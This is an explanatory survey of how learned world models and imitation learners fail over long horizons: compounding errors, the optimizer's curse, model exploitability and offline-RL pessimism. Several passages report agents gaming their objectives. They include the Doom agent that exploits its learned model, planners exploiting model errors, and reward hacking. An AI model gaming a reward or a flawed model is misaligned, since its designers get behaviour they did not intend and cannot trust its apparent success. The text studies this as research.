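The lemma contains no factor like $a$, because total variation counts a state as either right or wrong. If the robot's model predicts exactly 14.99 metres and the robot travels exactly 15, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a position in another city. The lemma is useful for counting rare, discrete mistakes, while the Lipschitz bound is useful for tracking small distances that may grow. This difference explains much of an apparent contradiction in research on imitation.

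### Learning to copy an expert

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated situation. It needs no world model, but errors can still accumulate. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb is in a position the expert never showed, so its next action may be worse.

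An older analysis suggested that, when every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations required grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic. They fit the policy with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also the standard loss for training language models. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected reward lost by copying is, with probability at least $1-p$, no more than

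$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/p)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If each step pays up to 1, $R$ grows with the length, and so does the loss, but only in proportion.

Their proof is based on whole runs. The learner and the expert are in the same situations until the learner first departs from the expert, so the share of runs with a departure is the same whether it is measured on the learner's runs or the expert's. If the learner would act differently somewhere in 2% of the expert's runs, it leaves the expert's path in 2% of its own. Even if all of those runs end in disaster, the learner loses at most 2% of $R$.

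That 2% need not rise with the length of the task if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, because longer demonstrations then also contain more examples to learn from. This advantage disappears if each step has separate parameters. The proof also assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. In tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with the total reward scaled to the same range at every length, the learned policy lost no more reward on longer tasks than on short ones.

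Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, appear to reach the opposite result. Their learner has only the expert's demonstrations, with no model of the dynamics and no way to experiment. The other conditions seem favourable, since the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable enough that disturbances die away exponentially both without control and under the expert's control. Yet they construct tasks in which the error of every smooth, deterministic learner, when it is deployed for $H$ steps, exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling. The value of $1.05^H$ is about 11 at 50 steps and 132 at 100.

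Their construction has two variables, $x$ and $y$, and two possible worlds. The demonstrations show how the expert responds to $y$ but almost nothing about how it responds to $x$. They look the same in both worlds, so the learner has to choose its response to $x$, a number $k$, without knowing which world it is in. With one choice of parameters, each step multiplies an error in $x$ by $1.4 + k$ in the first world and by $k - 0.9$ in the second. The error shrinks in the first world only if $k$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if $k$ is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $k$ works in both, and the best compromise, $k = -0.25$, lets errors grow by 15% a step in either world.

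Doing nothing would have been safe, because $x$ and $y$ naturally damp each other. Copying the expert's response to $y$ removes that damping. In simulations of such a system, random actions led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. During training, behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its errors in use grew, so the usual check on progress was misleading.

Several changes to the learner avoid the problem in this construction. It can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, a technique called *action chunking*. It can use a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by a random process and can vary its randomness with the situation. It can also hedge over time. If $x$ is multiplied at each step by the same unknown factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, the learner can subtract $1.1x$ at one step and add $1.1x$ at the next. One of these actions cancels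 the error completely, and before that the error at most slightly more than doubles. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, for instance because someone added noise to the actions. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the uncontrolled system is unstable and has enough dimensions, no method can avoid exponential growth from ordinary demonstrations alone.

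The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The expert's policy may be among the candidates in both, so misspecification does not explain the difference between their results. Foster and colleagues' result requires a learner that chooses *exactly* the expert's action nearly all the time, which is feasible for chess moves or words. A learner that predicts steering angles may always be within a thousandth of a degree of the expert's angle but never match it exactly. It then departs from the expert in every run, and the 2% in the earlier example becomes 100%. Rounding the angles to a fixed list makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

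Exponential growth is still a worst case. The simulated walking robot also had continuous actions, and its results did not deteriorate with length.

### Long tasks for language models

Language models choose from a finite list of words and word fragments, so small distances are less of a concern, but a long task gives them many chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never corrects itself, it completes $n$ steps without error with probability $p^n$. It succeeds half the time on tasks of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

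They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

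A wrong total carries over to all later totals, like the navigator's error with $a = 1$. Sinha and colleagues excluded this effect by checking only whether the model had added the latest number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. Earlier mistakes therefore raise the later error rate, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

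Larger models handled long histories better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they remained susceptible to errors in it. Qwen3 *thinking models*, which reason in writing before they answer, were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The finding may not extend to tasks in which a model has to rely on its earlier work.

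In a separate test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540.

To study tasks more realistic than adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was wrong.

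Newer models also do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate three-dimensional worlds in which each stage has to set off the next. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell by a similar amount when it used the coding tool Claude Code, and dropped sharply at around five steps without it. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Unlike the adding task, this benchmark doesn't isolate the cause, and the longer sequences may simply be harder to program.

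One remedy is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a false fact in the state of a text-based world model. The false fact persisted when the model predicted one step at a time from its own previous predictions, but its effect faded when the model reasoned its way to the later state without using its own predicted states as input.

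### Does replanning solve the problem?

A planner doesn't have to follow a fifty-step plan blindly. It can carry out the first few steps, observe where it has ended up and plan again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as repeatedly solving a finite-horizon control problem with an explicit model.

Frequent, reasonably accurate observations can keep the prediction error small. With $a = 1.1$ and an accurate observation every five steps, the gap between prediction and reality never exceeds 0.06, compared with 11.6 after fifty steps without observations. If each observation is off by 0.05, the gap stays below 0.15. Frequent observation is why a person can balance a broom for minutes with only a crude idea of where it will be two seconds from now.

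But an observation corrects only the planner's estimate of the state and can't undo what has already happened. A robot that takes a wrong turn can plan a new route and arrive two minutes late, but one that slides into a canal can't finish its delivery. Foster and colleagues measure this difference with a *recoverability parameter*, the largest expected loss from a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is two minutes for the wrong turn and the rest of the delivery for the canal. In a standard guarantee for learners that can ask the expert for corrections during training, the bound on the loss is proportional to this parameter, so corrections help much less when one mistake can make the task impossible to complete.

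Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each of 100 steps and can earn a reward of 1 per step. If each mistake forfeits one step's reward, the robot loses about 1 out of 100 on average. If the first mistake ends the run, it loses about 37 on average and has only a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake. Replanning after every step changes these figures only if it makes mistakes rarer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) states that when errors are irreversible, a task of $K$ steps with error probability $q$ per step fails with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For any fixed $q$ above zero, a long enough task will almost certainly fail.

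Replanning, even after every step, also doesn't correct an error that goes unnoticed, because each new plan starts from the same false record. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter in a database query or a wrong identifier persists in the working state of a language-model agent. Later steps reuse the result as if it were correct, and the final output can be consistent but wrong. As the work becomes more complex, agents tend to patch it locally instead of rechecking their earlier assumptions.

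Asking a model to check its own work only partly solves the problem. When Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the running total at every turn, Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their limited context and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when it no longer needs anything from the older ones.

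*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports a comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The strongest model still answered 94% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 66% for the weakest. After corrections, about 5% of the strongest model's answers would still be wrong, compared with 25% of the weakest model's. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

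Even when an error is visible and reversible, the correction depends on the model. Suppose the planner measures a deviation and chooses an action that should remove it, but the action's true effect is $c$ times the predicted one. The remaining deviation is then $1 - c$ times the old one. For $c = 0.5$ it halves at each step, so a crude model is good enough. For $c = 2.2$ each correction overshoots, and the deviation changes sign and grows by 20%. The deviation grows whenever $c > 2$, which is also the threshold above which the finance ministry's tax cut was worse than doing nothing. The ministry made that mistake once, but a planner that corrects itself ten times a second repeats it with every correction.

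More frequent feedback can increase a policy's errors. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies that carried out four or eight actions before observing the system again stayed closer to the expert's path than those that reacted at every step. The system was stable when left alone, but the learner's reactions to its errors made them grow.

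## How choosing the best-looking plan selects the model's errors

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. A plan's predicted value can be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it, and these cases can't be distinguished from the value alone. So even a model that overrates plans no more often than it underrates them will tend to overrate the chosen plan.

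### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the delivery robot has ten possible routes, each with a true value of 0. The model's estimate for each route has an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. This figure grows as the planner compares more routes.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Its real value |
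|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The figure grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching only about 4.9 for a million. But this assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If the errors have fatter tails, the best-looking estimate rises much faster as plans are added.

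The curse does not depend on the normal distribution or on the plans being equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes only that the estimates are right on average. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's estimate. On average, the best plan's estimate equals its real value, which is at least as high as the chosen plan's real value. So on average, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its real value.

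The disappointment shrinks when the plans differ more. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same random errors, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and is too optimistic by 0.54 on average. With plans worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best one 92% of the time and is too optimistic by 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still use the old numbers.

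Errors that all plans share do less harm. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three quarters of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so it is right on average. If a robot's model overstates its battery capacity by the same amount on every route, comparing more routes will not make that error larger.

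### When a wider search makes the choice worse

A choice that disappoints can still be a good decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as a misleading estimate of how well things will go. Suppose the routes' real values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the model's errors. The best-looking of ten routes then looks worth 2.2 but is really worth 1.1. The best-looking of 1,000 looks worth 4.6 but is really worth 2.3. The wider search doubles both the disappointment and the real value of the chosen route.

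That changes if the model's estimates are much more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the robot has ten familiar routes, which the model estimates exactly, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, for which its errors have a standard deviation of 3. The real values vary with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A planner that considers only the familiar routes gets 1.54 on average. If it considers all 1,010, it nearly always picks an unfamiliar route, because the best-looking of these has an estimated value of 10.2. That route's real value is about 1.0, a third less than the planner gets by considering only the familiar routes.

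Doing nothing is often the most familiar plan. Suppose that cancelling the trip is worth exactly 1, while every route is really worth 0 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. With one route to consider, the robot wrongly sets out 16% of the time. With ten routes it does so 82% of the time, and with a hundred it almost always does.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically and mix each one with a prior guess. If real values and errors are both normal, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and the prior guess is 0, the corrected estimate is

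$$\text{corrected value} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{estimate}.$$

If all the errors have the same size, this multiplies every estimate by the same number, so it corrects the prediction without changing the choice. If the error sizes differ, it can also change the choice. For the unfamiliar routes the factor is 1/10, which turns 10.2 into 1.0. The planner then picks a familiar route about four times in five, and its average real result rises to about 1.6, slightly better than if it had ignored the unfamiliar routes.

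Like Brainard's formula, this correction needs numbers that the planner may not have. As Ben-Haim objects, the probability distributions have to come from somewhere.

### Two policies in the wrong order

The optimizer's curse treats errors as random. But once training ends, the errors of a learned model are fixed, and every search runs into the same ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, studies what this means for the ranking of policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

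$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Under this definition, a model's accuracy matters only if it affects how the model ranks the policies. A model that overrates every policy by 30% still ranks them all correctly. But errors of no more than 0.1 can reverse the order of two policies whose real values differ by 0.1.

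The main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order and cases where every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality. The theorem also requires the set of available policies to contain at least one whose action probabilities the planner can adjust slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

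Suppose the planner can adjust two probabilities. The robot takes the canal path at one junction with probability $p$, and the second bridge at another with probability $q$. For small changes, the real reward rises by 2 points per unit increase in $p$ and 1 point per unit increase in $q$. In the model, these two values are swapped, so it correctly predicts that raising either probability helps but gets the trade-off between them wrong. If the planner raises $q$ by 0.03 and lowers $p$ by 0.02, the model predicts a gain of 0.04 points, but the robot actually loses 0.01.

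Each value function has a *gradient* at every policy, which is the direction of change that raises the value fastest. If the gradients of the model and of reality point in different directions, some small step raises the value in the model but lowers it in reality, so the model ranks the policies before and after that step in the wrong order. A model can avoid this only if the two gradients point the same way everywhere, in which case the model and reality rank all policies identically. The hardest part of the proof is extending this agreement from a small region to the whole space of policies, which relies on a policy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

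The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the reversals are not limited to poor policies that no planner would choose. A policy well inside this margin stays inside after a slight change, so the planner can still adjust the probabilities in every direction. Restricting the choice to almost deterministic policies does not prevent the reversals either.

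If two policies are both within $\varepsilon$ of the best in reality, such a reversal lowers performance by at most $\varepsilon$. But a planner can only compute which policies are near-optimal in its model, and these may perform very differently in reality.

The theorem is also limited to finite sets of states and actions, so it excludes a robot with a continuous position and speed. It doesn't cover robots that observe only part of the state either. And it proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The planner may never choose between those two, and the difference between them may be tiny.

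The paper also does not settle what happens when the planner has only a short list of policies. Its counterexample to a hoped-for general guarantee in this case is a task with three policies. One earns the full reward at every step, another earns less, and the third earns nothing. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so a planner can't choose the wrong one.

The definition is modelled on work by Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) on *reward hacking*, in which a planner pursues a reward function that ranks two policies differently from the reward function its designers intended. The new theorem covers both problems. Every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking by constructing a suitable wrong reward function, but not every case of reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the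 state, a wrong reward function can still reverse the ranking, but a wrong model of how the state changes can't.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since tiny reversals are harmless, the paper also gives a definition that ignores them. A model is *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if there are two policies where the first scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher than the second in the model but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in reality.

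Reversals this large require large errors. If the model's prediction is never off by more than $B$ for any policy, then a reversal of more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides is possible only if $B$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma gives the largest possible $B$ for a given horizon. Setting it equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the *safe horizon*

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta} + (1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right].$$

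Here each reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is again the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the effective horizon is at most $H$, the model isn't $\varepsilon$-exploitable with any set of policies.

For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The tolerance stays at 1 while the total reward grows with the horizon, so it becomes a smaller fraction of that reward. A designer who instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible reward can plan much further ahead with an accurate model.

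| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ | Safe horizon if $\varepsilon$ is 10% of the largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Any longer horizon is unsafe for some models with the same error. Suppose the robot can follow either bank of the canal. On one bank it never slips, and on the other, as in the earlier example, each step has a 1% chance of ending its run in the water. The model has the banks the wrong way round. With an effective horizon of 11, it predicts a total reward of 11 for the slippery bank and 10 for the safe one. With an effective horizon of 100, it predicts 100 and about 50. The true values are the reverse in both cases, so when the robot follows the model's prediction at a horizon of 100 and chooses the slippery bank, it loses on average about half the reward it could have had.

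Many models are less harmful than this. The paper gives two small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, in which every policy chooses its action with the same probabilities in every state. In one, the model's error $\delta$ is 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66. In the other, the error is only 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35. The theoretical limits on the reversal are 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will rank policies.

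The formula is also hard to use directly. It requires an upper limit on $\delta$ for every state and action, and a designer who had left out an important factor would probably set that limit too low. Since $\delta$ can be 1 for a model that predicts exact positions, the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ may be only two steps. Still, the general advice matches a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues, who found that planners should use a shorter effective horizon when they have little data.

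### How planners behave in learned models

Researchers met this problem in practice long before they had a theorem about it. For example, in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a game based on Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, but this did not work in the real game, where the agent did badly. When they made the model's predictions more random, the trick became less reliable, and agents trained in the noisier model did better in the real game.

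*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests a way to catch overrated plans before the agent carries them out. The agents control simulated robots using a fast learned policy and a planner, which tests 256 sequences of eight actions in a learned world model and refines its search four times. The model's predictions are partly random, so a plan may win because its imagined runs happened to go well. Tran and Yu therefore set those scores aside and run the winning plan four more times in the model, along with the actions the learned policy would take. The robot follows the plan only if its average advantage over the policy is more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's runs.

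They used the planner only during training, where it affects the experience the policy learns from, and then tested the policy on its own. The results below are for three tasks that require a robot arm to handle objects precisely.

| Use of the planner during training | Insert by hand | Assemble | Disassemble | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Always follow the plan | 53% | 29% | 14% | 32% |
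| Follow it only if it passes the check | 49% | 75% | 35% | 53% |

The check made a large difference overall, though not on the insertion task. Even unchecked planning was much better than none, so any exploitation did not outweigh the benefits of planning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting overrated plans. Fresh runs remove the luck of a particular draw, but they repeat the systematic errors of the model that generates them. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their check can't correct errors that affect both the plan and the policy's own actions.

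A planner can also exploit errors in how it scores predicted outcomes. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) tested planners in a simple environment with two rooms joined by a doorway. Many planners score an outcome by its distance from the goal in the model's internal representation. A position just across the wall from the goal can therefore score very well even if reaching the goal from there requires a long detour. In one world model, a standard planner that tried 9,000 imagined runs per decision reached the goal in 84% of short tasks and 13% of long ones. When it instead used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining, these rates rose to 100% and 73%. In a second world model, the learned estimate did not help on long tasks, where the planner succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 52% when it used distance.

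Sommer and Schilling also prove that better predictions don't necessarily fix this. Two models can both predict the next state perfectly and still differ on which of two goals is closer, because they represent the same states differently.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted reward of each plan that was carried out with the reward the agent actually received. Planners that follow the model's gradients were about as over-optimistic as planners that try random variations, even though they might be expected to find the model's errors more effectively. Every planner overestimated the reward by between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead, and by between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. Most of this probably came from the estimate of rewards beyond the end of the plan, which the training method deliberately skews upwards.

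*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards for a gradient-based planner that swings up a two-link pendulum. The paper attributes this to a short horizon and to replanning at every step. The result covers one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. A small average gap also doesn't rule out the planner exploiting model errors, because it could still choose the worse of two plans whose predictions are both nearly right.

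### Repairing the model

If the model is wrong about certain transitions, more real data could help correct those errors, but collecting it can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead uses human judgments of which of two imagined transitions is more realistic. Someone who couldn't demonstrate how to drive a racing car could still recognise that a car passing through a wall is unrealistic.

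A person comparing a model's imagined runs has to be asked which is more realistic. If asked which is *better*, they might well choose one where the agent walks through the walls of a maze, because it reaches the exit sooner, and this would reinforce the model's error.

Training adjusts the world model so that it assigns a higher probability to the transition the person preferred. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence $\sigma$, the method assumes that a person prefers sequence $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ with probability

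$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

A comparison conveys much less information than an observed transition. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small puzzle games, they needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy they got from a thousand observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and focuses on situations the model predicts poorly. To find them, it uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained to make the same predictions, and collects more comparisons where the networks disagree.

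In the test most relevant to exploitation, the researchers trained models on mazes, using 500 observed transitions per network, then corrected them with 1,600 comparisons. The figures are the share of transitions the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before correction | Comparisons from random situations | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
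| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW's advantage over comparisons from random situations is clear in the two smaller mazes but only about two percentage points in the larger ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW reduced the model's average error from 0.038 to 0.026, while comparisons from random situations raised it to 0.043, apparently because they can overwrite things the model already had right.

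In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than people, made all the comparisons without error. The researchers measured prediction accuracy and disagreement between networks, but not whether planners chose better plans with the corrected model. Higher accuracy makes a planner less likely to exploit the model's errors, but a maze model with 95% accuracy still gets one transition in twenty wrong, and one imaginary gap in a wall can be enough to make the planner choose an impossible route.

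### Staying where the model has data

The more common response is *pessimism*, which discourages or forbids plans that rely on transitions the model knows poorly. It is especially popular in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't check anything by trying it. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

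$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a).$$

Here $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in state $s$, for example by the disagreement within an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, stops an imagined run when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the planner can't collect any reward beyond that point. Sommer and Schilling use a simpler safeguard, limiting the planner's actions to a range around the recorded ones.

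In the example with 1,010 routes, suppose the penalty for an unfamiliar route is three times the standard deviation of the model's error. The best-looking unfamiliar route's score drops from 10.2 to 1.2, which is usually below the best familiar route's score. But if the ensemble estimates the standard deviation as 1 instead of 3, the penalty is only 3 and the unfamiliar route still scores 7.2, so the planner goes back to choosing overrated routes.

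An ensemble is particularly likely to underestimate its error when all its members have the same flaw. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot fits five copies of the one-speed formula to different samples of trips in the home district. All five put the robot's speed at about 1.45 metres per second, and they agree just as closely about a district where every street goes uphill and the real speed is 1.0. The penalty for disagreement is close to zero because the copies share the same wrong form. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data but doesn't reliably reveal misspecification. RENEW has the same weakness because it uses disagreement to decide which situations to ask about.

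Pessimism can also rule out good plans, even when the uncertainty estimates are good. An unfamiliar route that is really worth 4 would typically look worth 4, score −5 after the penalty and rank below almost any familiar route. If the recorded data come from a poor driver, most of the good routes may be unfamiliar. Bhamidipaty and colleagues criticise MOPO and MOReL for giving up some of the ability to generalise beyond the data, which is a main reason for using a world model. The arm-control results also suggest that caution can go too far. The most cautious rule would have been to reject every plan, which amounts to learning without a planner, and the agents that learned that way succeeded least often.

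A planner can instead average over several possible models and choose the policy with the best expected result. Suppose the robot's ferry is equally likely to accept robots, which would save 20 minutes per trip, or to turn them away, which would waste 5 minutes. A sufficiently pessimistic planner never tries the ferry, while one that averages over both possibilities tries it once and then acts on what it has learned. Over ten trips, the averaging planner saves 200 minutes if the ferry accepts robots and loses 5 if not, an average saving of 97.5 minutes. If a failed attempt could sink the robot, the pessimistic planner might well be right to avoid the ferry.

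*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) develops a Bayesian method of this kind and proves that it can have an advantage over conservative methods. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often the method has that advantage in real tasks.

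## When an action's apparent effect depends on luck, hidden causes or old behaviour

A completely accurate prediction can still mislead a planner. Records show what happened after people chose an action for their own reasons, under the conditions of the time. A planner chooses for different reasons, so the recorded relation between action and outcome may not hold for its choices.

### Copying the lucky runs

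Some methods learn to act from recorded runs without planning. The best known is Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the *return*, which is the total reward the run went on to collect. To use it, an operator enters a high return and carries out the action the network predicts. In effect, this is the action that usually came before a return that high.

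Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gambling game to show what is wrong with that question. The agent can take a sure reward of 1 or try one of two gambles, both of which lose on average. In the recorded runs, it chose each option a third of the time. One gamble averages −2.5, which is consistent with paying 1 or −6 with equal probability, and the other never pays exactly 1.

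Out of 300 recorded runs, about 150 end with a reward of exactly 1. In 100 of these the agent took the sure reward, and in the other 50 it gambled and won. A network that has to produce a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

With three million runs, gambles would still make up a third of the runs that earned 1, and the share would only be measured more precisely. The network has learned this share correctly, but selecting the runs that earned 1 removed the 50 in which the same gamble lost.

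Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of learning reliably produces the requested result only if the result contains no information about chance events in the environment. A reward of 1 does contain such information, because it shows that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. In the gambling game, each group could consist of the runs that took the same action. ESPER then labels every run with its group's average return and trains the network on those labels. Won and lost gambles both get the label −2.5, so a request for 1 leads to the sure reward.

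They compared the two methods with conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that estimates the average value of each action. The highest possible average score on every task is 1, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
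| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table gives Decision Transformer a score of 0.8 on Connect Four, but the text puts its average at no more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. The lower figure seems more likely, because a simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. The opponent in this test played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded runs came from a player who dropped every piece in that column, relying on the opponent's failure to block it.

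In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them. On robot-control tasks without randomness, ESPER and Decision Transformer performed about equally well overall. Most standard benchmarks also lacked randomness, which is probably why the problem had attracted little attention.

### Separating choice from chance

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker choice, between a 1% chance of 100 and a sure 10. A network that has to produce a return of 100 always takes the 1% chance, which is worth 1 on average. A good planner would choose the actions with the best value, averaged over everything it doesn't control.

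Their method replaces the return with a learned summary $z$ of the rest of the run. If $h_t$ is the history up to the present state, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reward, training imposes two constraints:

$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

The *mutual information* $I$ is zero when knowing $z$ does not help predict the other quantity. The summary can therefore record that the agent takes the long shot, but not whether it succeeds. A second network estimates the average return for each $z$. When the agent acts, it samples many summaries and follows the one with the highest estimate.

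Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's real average return then equals this estimate, provided that the environment behaves as it did in the data and the networks fit the data without error. The method therefore corrects for luck, but the guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift or misspecification.

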